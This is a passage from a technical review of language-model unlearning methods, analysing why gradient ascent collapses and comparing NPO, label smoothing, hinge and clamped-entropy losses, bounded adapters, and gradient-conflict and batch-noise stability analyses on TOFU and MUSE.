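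When gradient ascent pushes down an answer that is already unlikely, probability moves to whichever other answer was most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove for logistic regression that the target's probability falls and the leading alternative's rises. They also describe a general tendency for likely answers to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, which is stronger when the distribution has a sharp peak and the target is already improbable.

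The table shows the size of the effect for a model with four possible answers. It gives the probabilities after one step of gradient ascent applied directly to the logits, with a learning rate of 1.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

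Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.103. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. B's probability falls even though its logit rises by 0.20, because A's logit rises by 0.70. Four more steps against D would take A's probability to 0.99. Pushing down A has a milder effect because the probability it loses spreads over all three alternatives.

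Gradient ascent updates become more harmful as unlearning proceeds. At the start, the forget-set answer is likely, and suppressing it frees probability for other answers. Once it has become unlikely, the same update starts to concentrate probability on whichever answer is now most likely, and by then the logit gradient has reached its maximum size.

Squeezing can also spread to other prompts. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which extends the work with Sutherland, Ren (2025) lists three influences on the spread: how severe the squeezing is on the prompt being trained, how similar the other prompt is, and how confident the model already is on that other prompt. The effects of many updates on loosely related prompts can add up even when each one is negligible.

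Ren and Sutherland tested their account on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a fine-tuning method that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They used models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked many kinds of answer, including rephrasings and random sentences. The probability of almost everything they tracked fell, eventually including the preferred answers. The exception was the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding tokens of the preferred answer. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, as the probability lost elsewhere moved to tokens that the model already favoured.

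DPO combines ascent with descent, as gradient difference does, but the descent does not always undo the squeezing. Ren shows that the two cancel if they act on the same prompt for a single step. Over long sequences, they act on increasingly different contexts and no longer cancel. In a toy model with a 16-token vocabulary, training on random sequences with descent alone flattened the predictions, whereas equal amounts of ascent and descent made them more peaked. Gradient difference applies ascent and descent to different questions from the start, so its retain term probably offers only partial protection against squeezing.

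Measurements during unlearning support the first half of this explanation better than the second. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) sampled a range of answers from the original model, grouped them by probability and tracked each group during training. Under gradient ascent, probability first moved towards answers the model already considered likely, many of them rephrasings of the forgotten one. Later, the probability of those answers collapsed too. Under NPO, probability stayed on the rephrasings and the model did not collapse in the same way. Squeezing alone therefore does not seem to be enough to cause collapse.

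*ReLearn* (2025) reports that gradient ascent made the output distributions of two models more uniform, which the squeezing analysis does not predict. In a Llama-2 model, gradient ascent suppressed the top token, then the likely tokens that replaced it, and finally spread probability across random ones. A Gemma model's distribution also became more uniform, although it had started with one sharp peak, the case in which the squeezing analysis predicts the strongest concentration.

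A likely reason for the mismatch is that the analysis keeps the model's internal features fixed and pushes down only one answer in one context. Forget-set answers are mostly ordinary words, which are often likely in their context, and pushing down a likely word flattens the distribution (last column of the table). A token that gains probability from squeezing in one sentence may also be pushed down in the next.

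Squeezing is therefore a reasonable explanation for a model stuck on "running running running", since a sharply peaked distribution makes such loops more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this connection, but only as a possibility. Squeezing is a poor explanation for strings of unrelated tokens, which are consistent with the broader explanation that the weights have moved too far for the model to make useful predictions.

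### The rise and fall on TOFU

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues followed the whole process on the TOFU benchmark using Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained for ten passes over the forget set with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 32, and averaged the results over five seeds.

On the 1% split, forget quality, measured after every step, peaked at the sixth step for both gradient ascent and gradient difference, then fell drastically. Six steps use at most 192 examples, or just under five passes over the 40 questions. On the 5% and 10% splits, forget quality also rose and then fell, but it peaked below the passing threshold of 0.05 and then shrank to a tiny fraction of that value.

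Forget quality falls again because it penalises forgetting too much as well as too little. The reference model never saw the forgotten authors, but it still gives plausible answers about them a moderate probability. During gradient ascent, the unlearned model's probability for these answers falls to that level and then below it. In the two-answer example, if the reference probability were 0.4, the run would match it near step 60 and be far below it five steps later.

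Utility did not recover in the same way. It soon dropped to zero with plain gradient ascent on the 5% split. The model's predictions on questions about real-world facts, which were not unlearning targets, quickly diverged from the original model's, and its output became gibberish.

The low peaks on the larger splits probably overstate the difference from the 1% split. The test becomes stricter with more questions, and Zhang and colleagues used 200 for the 5% split and up to 300 for the 10% split. They also measured the larger splits only once per pass, or roughly every 6 steps for the 5% split and every 12 or 13 for the 10% split, so they could have missed a good period that lasted only a few steps. The later decline is far too large for the stricter test or the infrequent measurements to explain.

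### Why early stopping is hard to time

If a model improves before it collapses, the obvious remedy is to stop in between, and this has some theoretical support. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of a carefully chosen size can unlearn successfully in linear classifiers and small two-layer networks. It also gives a setting in which this does not harm performance on new data. Gradient ascent can therefore move a model in a useful direction even if continuing would make it collapse, but success depends on the size of the step.

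Early stopping is already common practice. According to *Stable Forgetting*, published TOFU scores for gradient ascent come from stopping early and selecting the best checkpoint. The scores are still poor, with a reported forget quality of about 10⁻¹³ and a model utility of 0.00 on the 10% split with Phi-1.5.

Zhang and colleagues found that the best time to stop varied greatly between tasks, with no pattern they could see. The two-answer example suggests one reason. With a learning rate of 1, the probability takes about 23 steps to fall to one half from 0.95, about 59 from 0.98 and about 155 from 0.993. A difference in initial confidence that would hardly show in the model's answers therefore changes the stopping time by a factor of almost seven. Adam should narrow this range, but examples within one forget set also start at different levels of confidence, so no single stopping step suits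 them all. Yu and colleagues found that training order, which a developer may know nothing about, also changes the speed of forgetting.

The window is also narrow. In the example, the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.03 in six steps, after nearly 60 steps in which little seems to happen. A developer who checks the model every ten steps could find the answer almost intact at one check and over-forgotten at the next.

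A more basic difficulty with stopping at the peak of forget quality is that measuring forget quality requires the retrained model, and a developer who had that model would not need to unlearn. The developer therefore has to stop on some other signal, such as the loss on the forget set or a drop in general ability. The loss shows how far the run has gone but not what loss a retrained model would have, and general ability drops only after some of the damage has happened.

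## Do bounded losses and bounded weights prevent collapse?

No outside signal reliably shows when to stop gradient ascent, so researchers have tried to make the run slow down by itself. Some replace the forget loss with one whose gradient shrinks as forgetting proceeds. Others keep the original loss and limit how far the weights can move.

### NPO: a preference loss without the preferred answer

Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimisation (NPO) from DPO, the fine-tuning method in which Ren and Sutherland observed squeezing. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same question, DPO minimises the average of

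−(1/β) log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

Here π(y) is the current model's probability for the whole answer, π_ref(y) is the original model's, σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a positive constant. A forget set supplies only rejected answers. Dropping the preferred answer's term and multiplying by 2 leaves

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

where p and p_ref are the two models' probabilities for the forget-set answer. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is

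∇L_NPO = W ∇log p, with W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Gradient ascent has the same gradient with W fixed at 1. In NPO, W starts at 1, because p initially equals p_ref, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. As β approaches 0, both powers approach 1 and so does W, so NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

The choice of β matters a great deal because p is the probability of a whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. If the probability of every token in a 20-token answer falls by a fifth, p/p_ref falls to 0.012. With β = 1, W is 0.02 and training on that answer has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, the default in a widely used software package for unlearning, W is still 0.78. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which introduced SimNPO, searched values of β from 0.05 to 7.5.

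### How much slower is it?

In the two-answer example, NPO changes the step from η(1 − p) to ηW(1 − p). The table compares the two methods from the same starting point, with a learning rate of 1 and β = 1. "Loss" is the model's ordinary prediction loss on the answer.

| Step | p, gradient ascent | Loss, gradient ascent | p, NPO | Loss, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
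| 60 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 65 | 0.01 | 4.46 | 0.21 | 1.58 |
| 70 | 0.00008 | 9.43 | 0.08 | 2.50 |
| 80 | 0.000000004 | 19.43 | 0.03 | 3.41 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁰⁸ | 939 | 0.0005 | 7.55 |

NPO and gradient ascent are nearly identical for the first 40 steps, so NPO keeps the slow start. But NPO gives a developer more time to stop, because the fall from just over 0.6 to 0.03 takes 21 steps, compared with six for gradient ascent. Between steps 80 and 1,000, gradient ascent adds 920 to the loss, while NPO adds about 4. After that, a tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to NPO's loss.

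Zhang and colleagues prove the same contrast for the logistic model in which gradient ascent diverges linearly. With a learning rate of at most 1 and otherwise similar assumptions, the distance NPO has moved after t steps lies between two multiples of

√n_f · log(Cηt/n_f + 1)

with a different constant C in each bound. These constants depend on β, and a small β makes the growth much faster. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, the loss reaches about 52 after 1,000 steps.

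NPO slows the divergence but does not end it. Its loss reaches zero only when p is zero, which no finite weights can produce, so training never reaches a minimum.

At the usual setting of β = 0.1, the lower bound on L_NPO would also permit complete collapse. L_NPO starts at (2/β) log 2 and cannot fall below zero. If the retain loss has a weight of 1, a run that lowers the total objective can therefore raise the retain loss by at most (2/β) log 2. This limit is 1.4 for β = 1, which is a real constraint. For β = 0.1 it is 13.9, while a model that guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.4. Any protection at that setting has to come from the fading gradient and the retain loss.

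### NPO's results, then and now

In 2024 NPO was a large improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU runs, only the NPO variants reached a forget quality above 0.05 on the 5% split. On the 10% split, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. Forget quality levelled off after several passes instead of falling again. The outputs were also readable. When asked about the jobs of an invented author's parents, the NPO model answered fluently but wrongly that they were a blacksmith and a midwife, while the gradient difference model repeated a fragment of a word.

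Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that the retain loss improved forgetting as well as retention. On the 10% split, forget quality rose as the retain weight increased from 0 to 2 but fell at 5, while utility rose throughout. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts, so the resulting model resembles a retrained one.

They then enlarged the forget set. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass at 20% and 30% of the authors. At 50% it scored about 0.001 until they raised the retain weight to 5, and at 90% they used a weight of 12. Both tuned runs scored above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. The statistical test did not become stricter for these larger sets, because it used a sample of at most 300 questions.

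By 2026 NPO was a standard baseline but no longer the best-performing method. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses it as one of several baselines on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. *BLADE* ran eight methods with five seeds each, and NPO ranked third to fifth in all six TOFU settings and both MUSE settings. On TOFU's 10% split with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO's utility fell to 0.39, against 0.59 for the retrained model, and plain gradient difference had a slightly better overall score than NPO.

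That comparison is somewhat unfair to NPO, which ran at default settings, while BLADE's learning rate and retention budget varied by benchmark. The overall score is the harmonic mean of utility, one minus the probability of the forgotten answer, and one minus the text overlap with that answer, so it also rewards a model for forgetting more than retraining would. On the 10% split, BLADE scores 0.80 and the retrained model scores 0.68.

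Other comparisons are mixed. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO scored 0.49 on the retain set and RMU scored 0.99. RMU also leaked less on direct questions about forgotten authors, but on indirect questions its leakage score was 14.55, compared with 3.15 for NPO. Dorna and colleagues, who compared NPO with seven other methods on TOFU, warn that different ways of combining the metrics can produce very different rankings.

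Without a retain loss, a model trained with NPO can still collapse completely. *Stable Forgetting* lists earlier results on MUSE's news articles in which NPO alone reduced the score for knowledge of the retain set from 55.2 to 0.0, the same drop as with gradient ascent.

### Smoothed Gradient Ascent

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, try to steady gradient ascent by adding data. They pair each forget example with K − 1 "normal" examples, which are either similar questions from the retain set or harmless text written by GPT-4o-mini. A smoothing rate r then sets the weights in the objective:

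L = −(1 − r(K − 1)/K) L_f − (r/K) Σ_k L_k

In this formula L_f is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget example and L_k is the loss on the k-th normal example. Setting r to 0 gives gradient ascent. Read literally, a positive r adds ascent on the normal data too, and a negative r adds descent on them. Writing a for −r(K − 1)/K makes the structure easier to see:

L = −(1 + a) L_f + a × (average loss on the normal data)

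For negative r, this is gradient difference with the normal data as its retain set, and the weight on forgetting always exceeds the weight on normal data by 1. The objective does not limit the forget loss. Pang and colleagues argue that the normal data change the direction of the update, so the model no longer moves purely towards a higher forget loss. They derive the r that makes each update shortest, but this value changes during training, so in practice they search for a good value of r and keep it fixed throughout each run.

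The method reduced collapse somewhat but did not prevent it. On TOFU's 1% split, the best r raised forget quality on OPT-2.7B from 0.05 to 0.40. On Llama-2-7B, it did not improve on gradient ascent's 0.007 when the normal data came from the retain set, but it reached 0.27 when the normal data was text from GPT-4o-mini.

In a harsher test on a Harry Potter book, gradient ascent raised OPT-2.7B's perplexity on ordinary text from 16 to about 10⁷¹. The best smoothing rate brought that down only to 670,000, which still left the model useless. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose less, from 9 to 47 with gradient ascent and to 11 with smoothing. On MUSE's news articles, the model kept 1.95 of its original 55.2 points of knowledge after unlearning with the smoothed method. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because the criterion they use requires only a score above zero.

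### The inverted hinge loss and clamped entropy

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* proposed the inverted hinge loss, which works on one token at a time:

L = 1 + p(correct token) − p(most likely other token)

This loss always lies between 0 and 2. In the two-answer example it equals 2p, which gives a step of 2ηp(1 − p). NPO with β = 1 gives 2ηp(1 − p)/(p + p_ref). When p_ref is close to 1 and the answer has become unlikely, the two steps are almost the same, so updates shrink in much the same way under both losses despite their different origins.

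In the results that *Stable Forgetting* collects, the inverted hinge loss protects the model but often forgets too little. On TOFU's 10% split with Phi-1.5, training all the weights kept utility at 0.51, almost the original 0.52, but forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁷, roughly the same as before unlearning. On GPT-Neo-1.3B with low-rank adapters, the hinge loss matched gradient difference at preventing the extraction of training data and did less damage to the model. Perplexity rose from 11.5 to 14.9, compared with 31.8 for gradient difference.

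BLADE's forget loss stops altogether once the model is uncertain enough. It uses the entropy of the next-token distribution, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, which is 0 when the model is certain and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The loss for one token is

max(0, τ log V − H)

with τ set to 0.7. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the threshold is 7.26, the entropy of an even spread over about 1,400 tokens. Beyond it, the gradient is exactly zero, whereas NPO's only becomes small. The token starts to matter again only if other updates push its entropy back below the threshold.

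The threshold does not depend on which token is correct. If the rest of the probability were spread evenly over the vocabulary, the correct token could keep a probability of 0.36 and still satisfy the threshold. The model would then still give the right answer whenever it chose the most likely token. This does not seem to happen in practice, since BLADE reduced the average probability of forgotten TOFU answers to 0.015 or less.

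BLADE proves that the gradient of the clamped loss is bounded, assuming that the logits and their sensitivity to the weights both stay within fixed limits. It calls the assumption about sensitivity natural for low-rank adapters. But gradients reached 100,000 in the *Stable Forgetting* experiment with rank-4 adapters, so adapters do not guarantee limited sensitivity. That run used an unbounded loss. A bounded loss may well keep the model away from weights where sensitivity is so high, but the proof assumes this without establishing it.

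Clamped entropy is one part of BLADE, which also trains only adapters, repairs retention between forgetting steps, and enforces a limit on the retain loss. BLADE's ablation on the Harry Potter books in MUSE changes one part at a time.

| Version | Forget-set knowledge | Verbatim recall | Retained knowledge | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| Entropy without the clamp (τ = 1) | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
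| No enforced limit on the retain loss | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| All weights trained, no adapters | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.306 | 0.459 |
| Gradient ascent as forget loss | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| NPO as forget loss | 0.457 | 0.997 | 0.662 | 0.009 |

In the third row, the forget loss was still bounded and the repair steps still ran, but the model lost most of what it should have kept. Removing the clamp did far less damage. A bounded loss evidently does not prevent collapse by itself, at least in this setting, though the ablation used only one seed.

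Gradient ascent and NPO failed in opposite ways, though BLADE describes both failures together as catastrophic. Gradient ascent destroyed retained knowledge, while the NPO version kept all of it but still reproduced the text it was meant to forget almost perfectly, presumably because NPO's fading gradient was too weak against the enforced limit.

### Limiting the weights

*Stable Forgetting* leaves the forget loss alone and changes the adapters. It applies a function φ to every entry of the low-rank product AB^T before adding the result to the frozen weights W_0:

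W = W_0 + φ(AB^T), with φ(x) = tanh(x) or φ(x) = sin(ωx)

Both functions stay between −1 and 1, so no weight can move further than 1 from its original value, however large A and B become. The method applies them only in the feedforward layers, where the growth was worst. It does not work for training all the weights, because applying φ to the full matrix would overwrite what the model learned in pre-training.

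On TOFU's 10% split, Phi-1.5 had a forget quality of 0.94 and a utility of 0.52 after unlearning with a rank-4 sine adapter (ω = 100). The ablation compares other functions in place of the sine.

| Function applied to the adapter | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (no upper bound) | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| Clipping to between −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.47 |
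| Tanh | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Sine | 0.943 | 0.52 |

All the bounded versions avoided total collapse, which supports the theory, but only the sine version passed the forgetting test, so boundedness cannot be the whole explanation. The cap is also loose, because it allows a weight to change by as much as 1, while weights in a language model are typically a few hundredths. Sine's advantage more likely comes from turning a low-rank product into a high-rank matrix, which can make more varied changes. Forget quality rose with ω until about 100, even though the bound is the same for every value of ω.

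*Stable Forgetting* reports different figures in different places, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. It gives the sine adapter's forget quality as 0.94 in one place and as an average of 0.72 over five runs in another, for what appears to be the same set-up. Tanh scores 0.34 in the main results and 0.024 in the ablation. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the text gives 0.85 to 0.92 and the table gives 0.42 to 0.48.

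The headline forget quality, a p-value of 0.94, is also hard to reconcile with the average truth ratios on the forget set. The average is 0.48 for the sine model, the same as before unlearning, and 0.63 for the retrained model. On 400 questions, a p-value of 0.94 implies that the two models' cumulative distributions of the truth ratio differ by at most about 0.04. The smoother gradients are probably real, but the forget quality needs an independent check.

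Bounded adapters may also be unnecessary when the loss is suitable. In the same results, a method that maximises entropy on the forget set and trains normally on the retain set reached a forget quality of 0.79 and a utility of 0.52 with plain adapters. With sine adapters, gradient difference and the inverted hinge loss scored 0.722 and 0.732, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bounding either the loss or the weights may therefore be enough, at least on TOFU. *Stable Forgetting* does not show whether an ordinary penalty on large weights would work as well.

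### Does a bound leave forgetting incomplete or shallow?

Forgetting is likely to be incomplete because the NPO or hinge gradient fades during training, while the retain gradient stays about as strong throughout. Training can settle where the two balance, and that point depends on β and the retain weight, not on how a retrained model would behave.

Several results fit this account, including the hinge loss that left forget quality at its starting level and the NPO version of BLADE that still reproduced text from the books. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* also found that NPO left probability on rephrasings of the forgotten answers. In BLADE's privacy tests on TOFU, NPO's PrivLeak scores ranged from −88 on the 1% split to −59 on the 10% split, which indicates far too little forgetting. But when Zhang and colleagues tuned the retain weight, their runs passed even with 90% of the authors in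 the forget set. This suggests that incomplete forgetting comes at least partly from the settings and that a bound does not make it inevitable.

BLADE errs in the other direction. Its PrivLeak scores, between 50 and 88, are far enough above zero that it leaks information too. The BLADE paper responds that strong performance on the retain set shows the forgetting is clean. Retain-set performance addresses the concern about general damage but not the privacy problem, because an attacker looks only at how the model treats the forgotten text.

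The model also sometimes answers questions about forgotten material with meaningless tokens. The team defends this too, arguing that obvious nonsense can be less harmful than a plausible false answer and that a developer could replace it with "I don't know". This is reasonable for dangerous or private information, but it abandons the aim of behaving like a retrained model, which would usually guess in fluent sentences.

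Shallow forgetting is a separate problem from collapse, and relearning tests for it better than any score taken at the end of the run. After one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, BLADE's overall score on TOFU fell by 69% on average. The BLADE team replies that an attacker would need both the model's weights and the original data to do this. It suggests that the forgetting is easy to reverse because training stops just after the forgotten text disappears, leaving no safety margin, and proposes adding an adversarial objective to create that margin. Combining NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation is another attempt to solve this problem.

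However, a bounded loss may not be the cause, because PDU, a competing method whose forget loss has no bound, lost 61% in the same test. A full pass over the forget set would also teach much of it to a model that had never seen it, so part of each drop comes from new learning rather than the return of old knowledge.

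## Why does training swing between forgetting and retaining?

With a bounded forget loss, there is a point where the forget and retain gradients can balance, but training doesn't always settle there. For example, when Maini and colleagues ran gradient difference on TOFU, training swung from forgetting back to retention. Such swings depend on the angle between the two gradients and on the size and noise of the steps.

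### How a step on one set changes the other

Write g_f for the gradient of the forget loss L_f and g_r for the gradient of the retain loss L_r. A small step w ← w − ηg changes the two losses by approximately

ΔL_f = −η g·g_f and ΔL_r = −η g·g_r

A step on the forget loss alone has g = g_f, so it changes the retain loss by −η g_f·g_r. If the dot product g_f·g_r is negative, which is called gradient conflict, the retain loss rises. A step on the retain loss alone would then raise the forget loss by the same amount.

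Most methods take a combined step, g = g_f + λg_r, which gives

ΔL_f = −η(‖g_f‖² + λ g_f·g_r)

ΔL_r = −η(λ‖g_r‖² + g_f·g_r)

Both losses can still fall when the gradients conflict. The table shows the changes for λ = 1 and an angle of 120 degrees, whose cosine is −0.5.

| Length of g_f | Length of g_r | Change in L_f | Change in L_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −7.5η | +0.5η |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5η | −0.5η |
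| 1 | 3 | +0.5η | −7.5η |

At this angle, one loss rises only if the other loss's gradient is more than twice as long as its own. The retain gradient usually starts out short because the model already fits the retain set, so the forget gradient dominates the first steps. These steps raise the retain loss and lengthen its gradient until the retain gradient dominates instead. The drop and slow recovery of utility on TOFU fit this sequence.

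Conflict between the forget and retain losses can't by itself make training swing repeatedly. With learning rate η, a small descent step along the exact combined gradient g lowers the total loss by about η‖g‖², so the two losses can't both rise, and the run can't return to weights it has already left. Repeated swings need another cause, such as steps that are too long, noise from random batches, momentum in the optimiser, or a schedule that alternates between the forget and retain sets.

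### Overshooting in one variable

The single-weight model, in which the two prediction losses share a minimum at w = 0 and have curvatures h_f and h_r, shows the effect of step length. If forgetting has weight a in the update and retention has weight 1 − a, the multiplier for each step becomes

J = 1 − η(1 − a)h_r + ηah_f

The table starts from w = 1, with a = 0.5 and h_r = 10.

| h_f | η | J | Next four values of w | Behaviour |
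|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13 | Steady return |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.60, 0.36, −0.22, 0.13 | Shrinking swings |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.40, 1.96, −2.74, 3.84 | Growing swings |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.10, 1.21, 1.33, 1.46 | Drift without swings |

The weight moves away from the minimum if the absolute value of J is greater than 1, and it swings from one side to the other if J is negative. The first three rows differ only in the learning rate. In the last row J equals 1 + η, which is greater than 1 at every learning rate, so the weight always drifts away.

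Both prediction losses are proportional to w², so in the second row both fall to 36% of their previous value at each step, even though w keeps changing sign. These swings in w would therefore not show up as a trade-off between forgetting and retention.

A visible trade-off appears if the two sets pull the weight towards different places. Suppose the prediction loss on the forget set rises with a constant slope of 2, roughly as cross-entropy does once an answer has become unlikely. With the same retain curvature and a = 0.5, the update is

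w ← w − η(5w − 1)

which balances at w = 0.2. From w = 0, a learning rate of 0.1 approaches this point smoothly. A learning rate of 0.3 gives 0.3, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.1875, so the model alternates between forgetting too much and forgetting too little. At 0.4 the weight jumps between 0.4 and 0 forever. After every odd step the weight has moved twice as far as it should, and after every even step the model is back where it started, so the final score depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

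### What random batches add

Real runs estimate both gradients from small random batches. Chang and Khanna include this randomness by replacing the fixed multiplier with a random matrix:

w_{k+1} = J_k w_k, with J_k = I − η(1 − a)H_{r,k} + ηaH_{f,k}

H_{r,k} and H_{f,k} are the average Hessians of the examples in the two batches at step k. Here, the run leaves the old minimum if the expected squared distance from that minimum, E‖w_k‖², grows without limit.

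Batch noise can cause this even when training on the full data would not. Take η = 0.3, a = 0.5 and h_f = 2, and suppose that half the retain batches have a curvature of 0 and the other half 20. The average is still 10, which would give a multiplier of −0.2 and a quick return to the minimum. But each batch gives a multiplier of either 1.3 or −1.7, so the squared distance from the minimum grows by an average factor of 2.29 per step.

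How much the batches differ depends on whether the examples curve the loss in the same directions, a property that Chang and Khanna call coherence. For a single dataset, they build a matrix whose entry for examples i and j is ‖H_i^½ H_j^½‖_F, where the subscript F means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The coherence σ is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix divided by the largest curvature of any single example. For n examples that each curve the loss equally in one direction, σ is n if they all share that direction and 1 if their directions are perpendicular. (The paper describes values close to 1 as a sign of close alignment, which appears to be a slip.)

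For unlearning, they pair each of the n_r retain examples with each of the n_f forget examples. Each pair gets a weighted average of its two Hessians, with more weight on the set that contributes more sampling noise, and σ measures the coherence of all these pairs. D is the average over the pairs, and λ_max(D) is its largest eigenvalue. With batch size B, the run is certain to leave the minimum if

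λ_max(D) ≥ √2 σ / (η[(1 − a)n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + a n_r √(n_f/B − 1)])

With 50 examples in each set and batches of 5, the expression in square brackets equals 150. If λ_max(D) is 2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the criterion guarantees departure for any σ up to about 106. For comparison, σ would be 2,500 if every pair curved the loss in the same single direction. A higher learning rate or smaller batches raise the cut-off. With full batches, both square roots are zero and no σ satisfies the criterion, because it covers only departures caused by sampling noise.

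Coherence is closely related to gradient conflict. Near the shared minimum, the retain gradient is H_r w and the gradient of the ascent objective is −H_f w. If the two Hessians are similar, the gradients nearly oppose each other and largely cancel, so the model barely moves. If the Hessians act in different directions, ascent can move the model along directions that hardly affect the retain set.

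Chang and Khanna tested the criterion on artificial Hessians, with 1,000 updates per run. They counted a run as divergent if its distance from the minimum grew a thousandfold, and kept the learning rate below the single-set limit so that only noise could cause divergence. The observed boundary closely matched the predicted one, especially for batches of 10 or more. The experiment is a good check of the algebra, but it involved no neural network.

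Chang and Khanna count leaving the old minimum as success, so the run in the first row of the table, which returns steadily to that minimum, is the most stable but fails completely. Unlearning therefore requires some instability around the old weights. This instability becomes a fault when the weights keep moving after the model has forgotten enough, or when they move in directions that the retained knowledge depends on.

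### Does memorisation make forgetting easier?

Surprisingly, the theory implies that examples a model has memorised individually should be easier to forget than examples it fits through a shared pattern.

Chang and Khanna derive this for a small two-layer convolutional network. Half of each input is a signal common to its class, and the other half is random noise. When the signal is weak, the network can fit the training labels only by memorising each example's noise. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so memorised examples curve the loss in different directions and coherence is low. When the signal is strong, the examples curve the loss in similar directions, so descent on the retain set counteracts ascent on the forget set more strongly.

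The proof supports this argument less than the paper suggests. It derives upper bounds on the numerator and denominator of σ, then compares the ratio of these bounds for very weak and very strong signals, but a ratio of two upper bounds does not bound σ. Even if it did, the ratio for very strong signals is at most twice the ratio for very weak ones.

The experiments are more persuasive. The team trained the small network on 50 examples and unlearned 25 of them, repeating each setting 20 times. Forget loss rose most in the settings where the network had a low training loss but a high test error, the usual sign of memorisation. They then trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise and unlearned 10% of the training set. After 400 steps, the average forget loss was 1.4 with a noise variance of 0.1, 2.4 with 0.3 and 5.5 with 0.5. All three models started with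 a loss of about 0.002, so differences in initial confidence do not obviously explain the result.

The two lower noise levels are hard to tell apart because their standard deviations were 1.6 and 1.3. A larger problem is that the results include the forget loss during unlearning but not the retain loss. The forget loss would also rise quickly in a model that was breaking down, so the results show that memorising models leave their minimum sooner, but not that they forget with less damage to retained knowledge.

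### How well do the assumptions fit language models?

The theory starts from a model with zero gradient on every example. A model fine-tuned until it can recite TOFU's answers comes fairly close to this, but a model pre-trained on web text does not, because it still predicts most passages imperfectly. Ascent then pushes the pre-trained model away from the minimum without needing any initial displacement, as in the constant-slope example, so the model can start to forget even if the minimum is stable under the linear analysis.

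The Hessians also have to stay fixed. This assumption is reasonable near the starting weights, where Chang and Khanna point out that unlearning begins, but less so as the model forgets and the curvature of cross-entropy decreases. The criterion also describes what happens after infinitely many steps of plain gradient descent, whereas language-model runs often last a few dozen steps and use Adam. Adam's rescaling changes the effective curvature, and its momentum can also cause overshooting.

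The criterion also can't currently be checked on a large model, because it needs a separate Hessian for every example. Chang and Khanna acknowledge this and hope for approximations that need less computation. They also leave open whether their account of memorisation applies to text that a language model can reproduce word for word. For language models, the theory is best treated as a source of hypotheses, such as that forgetting should be harder when the forget and retain sets share more structure, and that batch size should affect whether a run forgets at all.

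### Alternating ascent and descent

Researchers encountered this problem in image models before most work on language models began. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) trained a copy of an image classifier to match the original's predictions on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set. The loss oscillated, which made it difficult to optimise both objectives together. They attribute the oscillation to interference between the two objectives.

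SCRUB separates forgetting and retention in time. It runs one pass of ascent over the forget set, then one pass of descent over the retain set, and repeats. Further descent passes at the end repair any damage to retention. To make a ResNet forget a whole class of CIFAR-10, the schedule used two ascent passes and three descent passes. The batch size for each set (512 for forgetting and 128 for retention in that case) determines how many updates each pass contains.

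Alternating between forgetting and retaining makes the swings part of the schedule rather than removing them, and the final descent passes determine at which end the model stops. Kurmanji and colleagues list oscillation among SCRUB's remaining limitations and call learning-rate decay "crucial" for controlling it. This suggests that overshooting or batch noise caused much of the oscillation, because a smaller learning rate reduces both but does not change the angle between the forgetting and retaining gradients at given weights.

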